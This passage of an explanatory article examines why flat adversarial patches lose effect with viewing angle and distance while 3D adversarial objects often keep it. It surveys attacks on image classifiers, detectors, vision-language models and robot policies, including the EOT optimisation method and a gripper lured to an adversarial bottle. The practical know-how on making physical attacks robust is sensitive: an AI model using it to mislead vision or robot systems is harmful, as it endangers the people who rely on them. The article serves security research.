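# Why flat adversarial patches lose their effect when the viewpoint changes and 3D adversarial objects often keep theirs

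## Vision-language models, adversarial patches and adversarial objects

An adversarial patch is a flat printed pattern that causes a computer vision system to make errors. A 3D adversarial object is a solid object whose colouring or shape an attacker has tuned to cause such errors from many directions. Researchers have made both since 2017, at first to attack programs that label images, and later to attack models that combine vision with language and robots that run on such models. 3D objects often keep their effect when the camera moves, while flat patches lose theirs.

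*Beyond the Patch* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared a flat adversarial patch with a 3D adversarial object in simulation. A robot gripper with a camera on its wrist moved across a table towards a can of tomato soup. The table also held either a printed square or a mustard bottle with a similar pattern over its whole surface. When the camera was above the square, the square took up a good part of the image and the gripper usually went to it instead of the can. When the gripper came in low from the side, the square shrank to a sliver in the image, and more often than not the gripper carried on to the can. Part of the bottle's pattern faced the camera whichever side the gripper came from. Averaged over viewing angles from head-on (0 degrees) to edge-on (90 degrees), the square drew the gripper in 39.9% of trials and the bottle in 57.9%. The network that steered the gripper was a ResNet18,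 a small image network that takes no instructions in words, so large vision-language models may not share its weaknesses.

### How a vision-language model takes in a picture

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and outputs text or scores for how well an image matches some words. An image goes through several steps between the camera and the output, and an adversarial pattern works only if its effect lasts through all of them.

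Image processing in a vision-language model starts with resizing. The open model LLaVA-1.5 pads each picture to a square and shrinks it to 336 × 336 pixels, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). Commercial models keep more detail. Under the limits in Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*, older Claude models shrink a 1920 × 1080 frame to 1456 × 819 pixels, while models from Claude 4.7 on keep it at full size. At the "high" setting, OpenAI allows GPT-6 Astra at most 2,500 squares of 32 × 32 pixels, which shrinks a 2048 × 2048 picture to 1600 × 1600. Some older OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, shrink the picture and then cover it with tiles of 512 × 512 pixels.

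The model then processes the image as a grid of small squares, which are also called patches but are unrelated to adversarial patches. An image encoder, a network trained on large numbers of pictures, turns each square into a list of numbers that depends on the square and its surroundings. Many models then reduce the number of lists. Gemma 3 averages the lists from 4,096 squares down to 256, as *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes. Qwen3-VL merges every two-by-two block into one. It also passes features from three depths of the encoder into the early layers of the language model, which gives low-level detail a separate route into that model, as the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) explains. The resulting lists, called visual tokens, enter the language model together with the tokens of the user's question, and the language model produces its answer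 from both.

An adversarial patch 112 pixels wide in a 1920 × 1080 frame takes up about 16 tokens in a recent Claude model, which divides images into 28 × 28 pixel squares. An older Claude model shrinks the patch to 85 pixels, or about nine tokens. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks it to about 20 pixels, or roughly two of its 576 tokens. At that size, much of the pattern's fine detail is lost even without a change in viewpoint.

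A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Developers usually build one around a VLM. Early VLAs produced movements as tokens, the way a language model produces words, while newer ones add a separate action module that starts from random numbers and refines them into a movement. *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026) traces this change. In two current VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, the action module receives the scene only through the VLM's internal representation, according to *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026). If a pattern corrupts that representation, the action module has no other source of information about the scene.

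Unlike a VLM answering one question about one photograph, a VLA also acts in a loop, where each movement changes the next picture. Even simple tasks run to hundreds of frames (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Tex3D*), and a pattern that works in one frame may do little in another. Some frames also matter more than others, because an error does more harm while the gripper closes on an object than while it approaches.

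### Four kinds of attack

A *digital overlay* is a pattern that the experimenter pastes over some of the pixels in an image file, without printing or photographing it. This makes it easy to test thousands of overlays. But a pasted pattern can still face the viewer squarely when the surface under it has turned away. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) found that overlay tests predicted frequent success in close, steep views where the printed pattern almost never worked.

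A *printed patch* is a physical adversarial patch. The attacker optimises a flat pattern, prints it, fixes it to a surface and leaves it there. The patch must still work with the printer's colours, the camera's noise and any position the camera takes. Often the attacker has optimised it for a single camera position, called the anchor view.

With a *3D adversarial object*, the attacker controls the surface of a solid object. Graphics software represents the object as a mesh of corner points and triangles covered by a texture, or coloured skin. Chen and colleagues change only the texture, while other attacks alter the shape. A sticker designed as a flat picture is still a patch when it is put on a bottle. To compare flat and solid fairly, Lee and colleagues optimised their flat pattern on the top of a thin slab, using the same renderer and procedure as for the solid object.

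A *text-bearing object* carries readable words meant to steer the model and has no optimised pattern. It exploits the model's ability to read text, which developers train on purpose. The Qwen Team, for example, collected 30 million samples to make Qwen3-VL better at reading text in real-world images.

The label "3D" also applies to attacks on models that take in a point cloud, a list of positions in space, instead of a photograph. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of 3D Large Vision-Language Models*, Liu and Cheung (2026) attacked two such language models, PointLLM and GPT4Point, by shifting the points. These attacks don't involve a camera, so the results have no bearing on the effects of viewing angle or distance.

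### What counts as success

An untargeted attack succeeds if the system makes any error, while a targeted attack must cause the specific error the attacker chose, such as labeling a turtle as a rifle. Attacks on object detectors, which locate and name the objects in an image, often aim for disappearance, meaning that the detector reports nothing where the object is.

Targeted attacks are usually harder than untargeted ones. Liu and Cheung had an automated judge score, from 0 to 100, how well GPT4Point's descriptions matched a given description. Untargeted attacks cut the match with the true description from 48.4 to as little as 9.9, while targeted attacks raised the match with the attacker's description only from 4.2 to 27.7 at best. Lee and colleagues found the reverse with their wrist camera. A texture optimised only to disturb the gripper made it miss the soup can in 15.2% of trials, while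 one optimised to pull it towards the bottle made it miss in 81.8%. With the first texture, the bottle soon left the camera's field of view and the gripper recovered.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model and can compute its gradient, which shows how a small change in each pixel would change the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the model, and commonly builds the pattern on a different one, hoping it also works on the target. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of their main models, so GPT-6 Astra and Claude are black boxes to outsiders.

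The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials in which the system fails as the study defines failure. Lee and colleagues count every trial in which the gripper misses the can; they report separately a targeted success rate, the share in which it goes to the adversarial object. ASR has a flaw that matters a good deal for questions of distance and angle: vision systems also fail without any attack, and they fail more often in difficult views. Yuan and Zhang therefore report the attack gain,

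$$\text{attack gain} = \text{ASR with the attack} - \text{failure rate in the same views without it}.$$

Measurements from 2017 show the difference this makes. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, printed 100 small stop signs, together with adversarially altered copies, and photographed them from two distances. The detector was YOLO, a standard program for finding objects in images. With one of their three methods of alteration, the failures came out like this:

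| | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Clean signs missed | 35% | 72% |
| Altered signs missed (ASR) | 71% | 73% |
| Attack gain | 36 points | 1 point |

From further away, the attack no longer has any effect. Its ASR is slightly higher there because the detector struggles with small signs even without the attack. With another of the methods, the gain at 1.5 metres was minus 5 points, which is probably noise with 100 signs.

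The correction rarely matters for a targeted attack, because a classifier almost never labels an unaltered turtle as a rifle. Lee and colleagues instead address the problem by counting only starting positions from which the robot could reach the can without the attack.

### The dispute of 2017

Earlier work had shown that an image with small adversarial changes could still mislead a classifier after being printed and photographed. Lu and colleagues objected that those photographs were taken at short range, one per image, whereas a car passes through many distances and angles as it approaches a stop sign. They made both small and larger prints, fixed the larger ones to a real stop sign, and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. One altered sign was recognised as a sports ball in two frames and as a stop sign in all the others. A car that took a majority vote over successive frames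 would have stopped. They concluded that adversarial examples might prove a curiosity with little practical impact unless someone could build a pattern that worked in most viewing conditions.

Their evidence was good for the patterns they tested, each optimised on one still image, but weaker support for a general rule about distance. Their own data contained an exception. The signs they had altered to mislead a traffic-sign classifier carried coarser patterns, and those made with one method worked better from further away. At 1.5 metres, the detector found 7% of these signs, compared with 30% of the clean ones.

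Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, which first circulated in 2017, took up the challenge. Their answer was to put the changes of view into the optimisation itself. They called the method Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Ordinary attacks look for the pattern that does best in one picture. EOT looks for the pattern that does best on average over many randomly drawn views:

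$$\underset{x'}{\arg\max}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y^{*}\mid t(x'))\big]\;-\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),\,t(x))\big]$$

Here *x* is the original image or texture and *x′* is the altered one. *T* is the range of viewing conditions the attacker wants to cover, and each *t* drawn from it turns the texture into a picture under one set of conditions. *P* is the probability that the classifier gives to the attacker's chosen label *y\**. The second term penalises visible change, where *d* measures how different the altered and original versions look in the same view and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The attacker draws a batch of views, computes how each point of the pattern affects the average score, adjusts the pattern and repeats the process with a new batch.

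For a solid object, *t* renders the textured object at some angle and distance. Once the pose is fixed, each pixel of the rendered image is a weighted sum of texture points plus a constant, so the gradient can be passed back to the texture. Athalye and colleagues included every rotation of the object in their transformations, along with variations in lighting, camera noise and the colour errors of 3D printing. They then had a turtle and a baseball printed and took 100 photographs of each while walking around it. Google's InceptionV3 classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, something else wrong in 16 and a turtle in 2. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59 photographs and a baseball in 10. The classifier had recognised unaltered prints every time, so nearly all of these errors were due to the attack.

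The turtle showed that a pattern could keep its effect across viewpoints. It did not quite refute Lu and colleagues, because they had mostly tested a detector, which has to find an object before it can name it. The same group's *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, December 2017) then presented physical objects that misled both YOLO and a second standard detector, Faster R-CNN, though the changes to the objects had to be large.

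In the same month, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, applied a variant of EOT to a flat sticker. They averaged over backgrounds and positions as well as transformations to produce one pattern that would work in any scene. In their demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker beside the banana, it labelled the picture "toaster" with 99% confidence. They argued that a classifier learns to detect the most conspicuous thing in a picture because it must give the whole picture one label, and that the sticker was more conspicuous than any real object. By that reasoning, a VLM would not necessarily fail in the same way, because it can name several things in one scene.

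Brown and colleagues got most of their results by digitally overlaying the patch on test images, 400 for each patch size. They also tried a printed patch on a commercial phone app that they had not used in training, and it had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. They wrote that an attacker would not need to know the camera angle in advance. This claim went further than their method, because the transformations they describe moved, resized and rotated the patch within the picture but did not tilt it away from the camera.

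## What viewing angle and distance do to a flat pattern

What tilting and moving away do to a flat pattern follows largely from the geometry of a camera, before any network comes into it.

### The footprint of a tilted square

The usual model of a camera is a pinhole. A point *X* metres to the right of the camera's axis, *Y* metres above it and *Z* metres in front of the camera appears *fX/Z* pixels to the right of the image centre and *fY/Z* pixels above it, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. A square patch of side *s* that faces the camera from distance *d* is therefore *fs/d* pixels wide and *fs/d* pixels tall in the image.

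Now turn the patch about its vertical axis until the viewing angle is *a*. Its height in the image barely changes, but its left and right edges draw together and its width shrinks by the factor cos *a*. This is called foreshortening. The projected footprint, the area in pixels that the patch covers, is then

$$A \approx \left(\frac{f s}{d}\right)^{2}\cos a$$

The formula is approximate because one edge of the turned patch is closer to the camera than the other, so the square appears as a trapezoid in the image. For a 20 cm patch at 1 metre and 60 degrees, the two edges are 219 and 184 pixels high instead of 200 each. The area is still within 2% of the formula's value.

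A camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a frame 1,920 pixels wide has a field of view of about 88 degrees. Viewed head-on from 1 metre, the 20 cm patch covers 200 by 200 pixels, or 40,000. At 3 metres and 60 degrees, it covers about 67 by 33 pixels, or 2,200. The distance reduces the area in the image by a factor of nine and the angle halves it again, so the patch covers about one eighteenth as many pixels.

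Small tilts only slightly reduce the patch's area in the image. The patch keeps 87% of that area at 30 degrees and 71% at 45 degrees. Doubling the distance leaves only 25%, about the same as a 75-degree tilt.

### From pixels to tokens

Suppose software shrinks the frame to 448 pixels wide and the image encoder cuts it into tokens of 14 by 14 pixels. The head-on patch is now 47 pixels across and has the area of about 11 tokens. At 3 metres and 60 degrees, the patch measures 16 by 8 pixels, which is the area of about 0.6 of a token, and any token that contains part of the patch also contains some of its surroundings.

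These settings are illustrative. InternVL3.5 comes close to them when it takes an image as a single 448-pixel view, but it merges each block of four squares into one token before the language model, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models*. It can also split a large image into several views. Other developers have dropped the fixed input size. Alibaba did so with Qwen2-VL, according to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), and the number of tokens in its Qwen models now grows with the size of the image. According to the formulas in *VTCBench* (2025), one token covers 28 by 28 pixels in Qwen2.5-VL, GLM-4.1V and Kimi-VL, and 32 by 32 in Qwen3-VL.

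The table compares the same two views across several models, applying Anthropic's and OpenAI's resizing rules to their respective models. It assumes that the frame keeps its proportions when it shrinks and that Qwen3-VL receives it at full size.

| Setting | Frame width after resizing | Pixels per token side | Tokens, 1 m head-on | Tokens, 3 m at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative case | 448 | 14 | 11 | 0.6 |
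| InternVL3.5, single view | 448 | 28 | 2.8 | 0.15 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "low" detail | 512 | 32 | 2.8 | 0.15 |
| Claude before 4.7 | 1,456 | 28 | 29 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | 1,920 | 32 | 39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 1,920 | 32 | 39 | 2.2 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 1,920 | 28 | 51 | 2.8 |

Moving from 1 metre head-on to 3 metres at 60 degrees cuts the number of tokens covering the patch by the same factor of 18 in every row, because no resizing rule changes the fraction of the image that the patch fills. But the number of tokens at the start differs a lot between models. A recent Claude model uses as many tokens for the patch at 3 metres and 60 degrees as InternVL3.5 does at 1 metre head-on. Higher resolution helps a model see small things, including adversarial patches.

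Having too few tokens and having too few pixels are slightly different problems. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, separated the two in Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3. They collected questions that the models answered wrongly from the whole picture but correctly after a zoom into the relevant region. They then enlarged that region using only the pixels the model had already received, which adds tokens but no information. With pictures shrunk to a seventeenth of their original pixels, close to the loss in the example above, this repaired 47–73% of the failures, depending on the benchmark. Enlarging a random region repaired 1–3%. So in many cases the detail had reached the model but was represented by too few tokens.

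Their questions were about ordinary objects and text, and an adversarial pattern may behave differently. Still, a VLM that crops and enlarges parts of a picture before answering could restore some of a distant patch's effect. The distance at which a patch fails would then depend on which parts the model enlarges as well as on the camera.

### What the pattern loses

The simplest effect of distance or a steep viewing angle is that the patch covers fewer pixels, so it makes up less of the input from which the network computes its output. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) tested a patch meant to stop the detector YOLOv3 from finding anything in a scene. The patch suppressed far more detections when it was 30% as wide as the image than when it was 12% as wide.

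Tilt also compresses the pattern in only one direction. At 60 degrees, a circle becomes an ellipse half as wide as it is high, and a 45-degree line steepens to 63 degrees. Moving the camera closer restores the lost pixels but not the original shapes, so a tilted patch looks different from a distant one even when both cover the same number of pixels.

Fine detail disappears well before the patch does. A camera can record a repeating pattern only if each repeat covers at least two pixels, which is the sampling limit. For vertical stripes that repeat every *p* metres, on a patch turned about its vertical axis, this means

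$$\frac{r f p \cos a}{d} \ge 2$$

where *r* is the factor by which software shrinks the frame. Let the 20 cm patch carry black and white stripes, each 5 mm wide, so that the pattern repeats every centimetre. In the full frame at 1 metre, each repeat covers 10 pixels. At 3 metres it covers 3.3, and turning the patch to 60 degrees reduces that to 1.7, which is too few. Horizontal stripes on the same patch would still cover 3.3 pixels per repeat and survive. In the frame shrunk to 448 pixels, the vertical stripes are already near the limit at 1 metre, with 2.3 pixels per repeat, and are lost beyond about 1.2 metres even head-on.

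Past the limit, the stripes blend into grey. If the software skips pixels instead of averaging them, the stripes may turn into broad false ones. Real adversarial patterns are less regular than stripes, but they are affected in the same way. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a change of scale, whether from software or the camera's position, mixes neighbouring colours and smooths away a patch's fine detail.

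At 90 degrees the footprint is zero, and beyond that the camera sees the back of the patch or of whatever it is stuck to. No optimisation helps here. Of all the directions from which a camera could look at a patch, the share within *a* degrees of head-on is (1 − cos *a*)/2. A patch that works at every angle up to 60 degrees therefore covers a quarter of them, and a perfect one would cover half. (A solid object always turns some side to the camera, so its footprint does not vanish in this way.)

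### Why rotation within the picture does less harm

Rolling the camera about its line of sight changes neither the distance nor the viewing angle. The patch rotates in the image but keeps its area, proportions and detail. Yuan and Zhang found that roll weakened their patches less than other camera movements did, and attributed this to the patch still covering the same area in the image.

The geometry guarantees that the patch's information is still there in a new orientation, but not that a network will respond to it. *Patch Attack Invariance* (Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina, 2021) showed that the response depends heavily on how the attacker optimises the patch. The study optimised patches to make ResNet-50, an image classifier, output a chosen label, and grouped 15 such labels by how easy they were to produce. For the easiest and middle groups, a patch optimised in one orientation succeeded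 nearly every time in that orientation and failed as soon as it turned. Including all rotations in the optimisation raised average success over a full turn from 8% to 81% for the five easiest labels. For the middle five, the patches then worked 40–80% of the time at any rotation, but their peak success rate was lower.

Such preparation is not always enough. The YOLOv3 patch that Schack and colleagues tested had been trained with rotations, yet it failed when they rotated it more than 20 degrees within the picture, while it tolerated tilts of up to 40 degrees. Judging by the footprint, one would expect the opposite. Both the printed and digital patches behaved this way, so printing was not the cause. Perhaps the rotations in training covered too small a range. Anthropic and OpenAI warn that their VLMs may also misread rotated images.

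### Does the failure of flat patches follow?

The case against flat patches can be set out in three steps:

1. A patch works because the network responds to particular features in the patch's image.
2. The image of a flat surface changes with viewing angle and distance.
3. Outside some range of angles and distances, these changes remove the features, and the patch stops working.

There is good evidence that the features matter. Bagley and colleagues placed patches on pictures of people and measured the average precision of YOLOv2, a score for how well the detector finds the people. The score without a patch was 100 by construction. It fell to 92 with a patch of random noise, 25 with an optimised patch from earlier work, and 16 with their own best patch. Most of the effect therefore comes from the pattern, and only a small part comes from covering part of the person.

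In the same experiments, Bagley and colleagues varied the number of superpixels, or areas of uniform colour, in their patches. The attack was ineffective below about 1,000 superpixels and became much stronger at about 1,000, but adding more made no further difference. This gives only a rough idea of how much detail a pattern needs, and the threshold may well be different for other models. But in the illustrative case, the adversarial patch at 3 metres and 60 degrees has only about 120 pixels left, too few to show 1,000 separate areas of colour.

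That a flat surface changes its appearance is a matter of geometry, and not in doubt. Suppose the camera moves, so that a point *P* on the patch has the new coordinates *RP* + *T*, where *R* is a rotation and *T* a shift. If *n* is the direction perpendicular to the patch and *D* the distance from the first camera position to the patch's plane, every point on the patch satisfies *n*ᵀ*P* = *D*. Hence

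$$P' = RP + T = \left(R + \frac{T\,n^{\top}}{D}\right)P$$

A homography, a mapping described by a single 3 × 3 matrix, takes the whole pattern from one view to the other. It can be reversed unless one of the views is edge-on, so with unlimited resolution an image of a tilted patch would contain everything that a head-on image contains, and a network could in principle undo the tilt. The patch loses its effect because the image has a limited number of pixels and because of how the particular network responds to altered shapes. An attacker can partly counter both problems by choosing coarser features or by optimising the pattern for many views.

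### Patterns made for tilt

Lennon and colleagues tested how well patches can be optimised for tilt. They inserted patches into photographs with the correct perspective and optimised each one either for head-on viewing only or for tilts of up to 20, 40 or 60 degrees either way. Then they tested every patch at all angles.

Training on a wider range of tilts helped, though going beyond about 30 degrees added little. Averaged over tilts from −90 to +90 degrees, success for the five easiest labels rose from 34% with head-on training to 52% with training up to 60 degrees. For the five hardest, it stayed between 6% and 9%, so the choice of label mattered more than the training range. Success always fell steeply at around 60 degrees and was zero by 70 degrees in almost every case.

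A patch still covers half of its head-on area in the image at 60 degrees and a third at 70, so the loss of area alone doesn't explain such a sharp drop. The pattern is also compressed in one direction, which probably contributes. The way success is measured makes the drop sharper too, because a targeted attack fails as soon as any other label scores higher than the target, even if the patch's influence has declined only gradually.

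These tilts were simulated on a digital patch, and the attacker had full access to the model. Schack and colleagues give some reason to trust simulated rotation. In their tests, rotation affected digital and printed patches in much the same way, though the digital patches were stronger, but changes in colour and lighting affected the two quite differently. The exact angle at which the patch fails is less certain, because it was measured on ResNet-50 and might be higher for a VLM that receives more pixels.

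An attacker can also stretch a pattern in advance, as road painters stretch letters so that drivers see them in proportion. This moves the range of good angles, but the pattern then looks distorted head-on. Optimising for many angles requires features that a network still responds to when they are squeezed by different amounts. *AngleRoCL* (2025) attempts this by using an image generator to produce patches that should fool object detectors from many angles. Although all the training views came from one distance, the patches' success rate fell by only 4.4 percentage points, to 87.3%, between a close and a far test. Yuan and Zhang found that optimising over changes of perspective widened the range in which a patch worked but did not remove its limits.

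### Patterns made for distance

The obvious way to counter the effect of distance is to make the pattern's features coarser. If the stripes in the example were 5 cm wide instead of 5 mm, they would stay above the sampling limit out to nearly 12 metres head-on and nearly 6 metres at 60 degrees, even in the frame shrunk to 448 pixels. Lu and colleagues' results with some of their coarser stop-sign patterns had already suggested this.

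Only four such stripes fit on the patch, however. Coarse features survive because there are few of them, but a pattern with too few features may not mislead the network in the first place. Bagley and colleagues looked for a compromise by letting the optimisation choose the boundaries of the superpixels as well as their colours. Simplifying a finished patch into superpixels did not improve it. They then showed the patches on a screen held against life-size cardboard figures, at distances of 2 to 9 metres and horizontal angles of up to 45 degrees. Their patches usually beat the older design, but all the optimised patches tended to weaken with distance, and the results occasionally jumped sharply at particular distances.

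A moving camera makes the compromise harder, because a pattern suited to long range may not be the best one close up. Lee and colleagues faced this problem with their mustard bottle, whose texture had to work as the gripper approached. They optimised for distant views first, then added fine detail for near ones. The bottle attracted the gripper in 80.4% of trials, compared with 73.7% when they mixed all distances from the start and 67.0% when they began with near views. Beginning with near views worked less well because later optimisation for distant views blurred the fine detail already in the texture. The order of optimisation applies equally to a flat pattern, although they tested it on a solid object and a ResNet18 policy.

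Training on more distances also helped Lennon and colleagues' flat patches. Average success for the five easiest labels rose from 31% with a single training distance to 67% with a range of 4 to 10 arbitrary units. Even within the trained range, patches that appeared larger succeeded more often.

A more awkward objection to the third step of the argument is that the attacked object also loses pixels as the camera moves away. An attack that has to produce a particular false label needs enough pixels to show its features, but one that only has to hide a person has less evidence to overcome. *AdvSerial* (2026) reports tests of pedestrian detectors on a person walking from 5 to 30 metres away from the camera. Without the adversarial pattern, the detectors picked up the person steadily over their normal range in good light. With the pattern, Faster R-CNN and a transformer-based detector were fairly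 reliable close up and got worse at medium and long distances. The attack worked better at longer distances in those tests, and poor detection of distant people in general does not explain this.

Bagley and colleagues also tried to hide people but saw the opposite trend with YOLOv2, over shorter distances and with different patterns. The effect of distance on hiding attacks therefore depends on whether the detector loses the pattern or the person first. The argument from lost features is more reliable for targeted attacks, and most reliable for steep angles, where the patch can shrink to a sliver while the object behind it stays clearly visible.

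## Where flat patches succeed and fail in measured scenes

Geometry and simulated tilts suggest that a flat patch should work from the front and stop working at around 60 to 70 degrees. Tests with printed patches mostly fit this, but the angles at which patches fail are less regular than the footprint formula implies, and some flat patterns keep working at much wider angles than others.

### The operational envelope

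A patch usually stays where it is while cameras pass at different distances and angles, so one success rate says little about it. Yuan and Zhang instead describe a patch by its operational envelope, the set of viewing conditions in which it works after someone has fixed it in place. They write a viewing condition as θ, which covers the direction in which the camera points, the camera's position relative to the object, and settings such as zoom. If *S*(θ) is 1 when the attack succeeds and 0 when it fails, the envelope is

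$$\mathcal{E} = \{\theta \in \Theta \mid S(\theta) = 1\}$$

where Θ contains every condition under study. Nobody can photograph all of these, so in practice Yuan and Zhang sample many conditions, sort them into bins and report the success rate in each bin. The measured envelope therefore has soft edges. A patch may work in 60% of the pictures from one range of distances and angles, and in 20% from another.

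To get enough samples, the researchers build a digital copy of a real scene. They start with photographs of the scene without a patch, taken from many sides. Software turns these into a model made of soft, semi-transparent coloured blobs, a technique called Gaussian splatting, and can then draw the scene from positions where nobody took a photograph. The researchers choose an anchor view, optimise a patch for that one picture with an existing attack method, and insert the patch into the model, where its pattern stays fixed.

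Inserting the patch is the hard part, because many arrangements of blobs look right from the anchor view. The pattern could float in front of a road sign or spill onto the wall behind it and still look right from that view, but it would look wrong from anywhere else. Yuan and Zhang recolour the blobs that already form the sign's surface and add new ones for the fine detail. The new blobs may move only slightly from a plane fitted to that surface. Without them, the colour error inside the patch rose from 0.127 to 0.333.

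### Printed patches in seven scenes

Yuan and Zhang checked their digital copies against printed patches on seven objects: three traffic signs, a book, a binder, a laptop and an envelope. They took about 305 photographs per scene, estimated the camera's position for each one, and rendered the digital scene from the same position. The targeted attack was on a Vision Transformer (ViT), an image classifier that processes pictures as a grid of squares. Many VLMs use a similar network as their image encoder, but this one outputs only a label.

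The table gives the success rate in the photographs, in AdvScene's renders, and in a simpler test that pastes the patch onto a picture of the clean scene.

| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | AdvScene render | Pasted overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 58.55% | 50.02% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 31.71% | 57.66% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 0.00% | 59.85% |
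| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 63.74% | 44.47% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 53.40% | 47.19% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 61.63% | 55.60% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70% | 42.17% | 13.89% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 34.79% | 8.33% |
| All photographs | | 45.26% | 45.96% | 51.72% |

Within 1 metre, the printed patches' success rate fell with angle much as the geometry predicts, halving between the first two ranges of angle and dropping almost to zero beyond 45 degrees. For nearly head-on views, distance had little effect until about 3 metres, after which the success rate fell from roughly 60% to 25%. There are no results for steep views from more than 3 metres away.

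The patches had their highest success rate in the table, 66.89% of photographs, between 1 and 3 metres and beyond 45 degrees, where one would expect one of the lowest. Yuan and Zhang do not comment on this result, and neither their paper nor its appendices give the number of photographs in each cell of the table. The number for this cell can't be worked out from the overall averages, which are consistent both with it containing almost none of the photographs and with it containing a third of them.

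A fault in the photographs seems unlikely, because renders from the same positions succeeded nearly as often. But each cell mixes results from seven objects and seven patches. If most of the steep views at this distance came from one scene with a strong patch, the result would reflect that scene more than the angle. The paper also does not define how the angle was measured, which could matter. If Yuan and Zhang measured it from the anchor view instead of from the perpendicular to the surface, and the anchor view was itself from one side, a camera 45 degrees away could be facing the patch head-on.

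The same doubts apply to the 0.19% cell, even though it agrees with the geometry. There is good evidence that these patches could fail almost completely in close, steep views, but the table does not establish a general cut-off angle.

Two other tests with physical patches cover smaller ranges. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) tested 24 cm printed patches worn by a person, with 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. The patches hid the person best head-on and from 1 to 1.5 metres, and still worked acceptably at 30 degrees to either side. Bagley and colleagues, who also tried to hide people, used cardboard figures and expected the effect to be strongest head-on and weaker towards either side. Their detector also found the figures less often from further away when the figures carried no patch or only random colours, so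 the adversarial pattern did not cause some of the failures at long range.

### What pasted overlays get wrong

The overlay in the table used the same patch and clean scene as the AdvScene render. Software reshaped the flat pattern to suit the camera position and pasted it onto the scene. The overlay's worst error was in close views beyond 45 degrees, where it predicted success in 59.85% of pictures but the printed patch succeeded in 0.19%. Yuan and Zhang attribute this error to the overlay's front-facing appearance.

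Their summary score makes this error hard to see. For any group of pictures, they define

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \left|\text{ASR in the simulation} - \text{ASR in the photographs}\right|$$

The overlay scored 93.54% across all photographs, but it predicted far too many successes in close views beyond 15 degrees and too few in the six other cells. These errors largely cancelled out in the overall figures, where the gap between overlay and photographs is only 6.5 percentage points. The average gap is 19 points when each cell has equal weight.

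AdvScene benefits from the same effect. Its overall consistency is 99.30%, but the average gap per cell is about 6 points, and past 3 metres it overestimated success by 17 and 15 points. Yuan and Zhang suspect that small errors in the digital scene and the camera position matter more when the object covers few pixels, and they base their later conclusions on near and medium distances. A high score within a single cell can also be misleading, because consistency would be 100% even if the printed patch worked in only half of the pictures and the simulated patch worked only in the other half.

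AdvScene is still clearly better than the overlay, especially in close, steep views, where the overlay was least accurate. AdvScene's results for distant views are less trustworthy.

### Tests in 87 digital scenes

Yuan and Zhang then ran much larger tests without printing anything. They used 59 scenes from CO3D, a collection of everyday objects photographed from many sides, and 28 driving scenes from Waymo that contain traffic signs. They attacked three image classifiers (ViT-B/16, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt) and two object detectors (YOLOv8 and RT-DETR), but no VLMs. By default, the patch covered 20% of the object.

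The tests in each scene varied nine aspects of the view, such as distance or horizontal angle, with 91 values for each aspect and three slightly different versions of every value, for a total of 2,457 views per scene. Only one aspect varied at a time, so the tests don't show what happens when a camera moves back and to the side at once.

On CO3D, targeted attacks worked over the narrowest range of views. They succeeded most often near the anchor view, and their success rate dropped sharply as the camera moved around the object, changed its distance or shifted the object towards the edge of the picture. Untargeted attacks and attacks that made an object disappear worked over a wider range, although their attack gain also fell with larger changes. The wider range makes sense for untargeted attacks, because they can succeed with a different wrong label in every view.

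Zooming in usually helped the patch, until the effect levelled off or the picture lost too much of the surroundings. Larger patches also succeeded more often, which gives an attacker some extra range, but every size lost its effect at steep angles and unfavourable distances. Round and square patches worked over similar ranges of angle and distance.

The Waymo tests only covered attempts to make traffic signs disappear. The attack gain fell faster than on CO3D, probably because the signs were smaller, further to one side and in front of busier backgrounds. The envelopes were also lopsided, because a car passes a roadside sign on one side and the anchor views were not head-on. Moving the camera one way could give a more frontal view of the sign, while moving it the other way gave a more oblique one. A test that only reports "30 degrees from the anchor view", without the direction, can therefore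 combine an easy view with a hard one.

YOLOv8 and RT-DETR responded differently to the same movements. Yuan and Zhang suggest that YOLOv8 depends more on local texture near the sign and RT-DETR more on the wider context, though they did not test this explanation. The conditions under which a patch works on one system may not be the same for another, even in the same scene.

The patches also did not carry over well between scenes. Yuan and Zhang optimised a targeted patch for an object, such as a book, in one CO3D scene and tested it on the same kind of object in other scenes. The success rate dropped close to the rate for pictures without a patch. Unlike the patch by Brown and colleagues, these patches were not designed to work in any scene.

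### Which preparation widens the envelope

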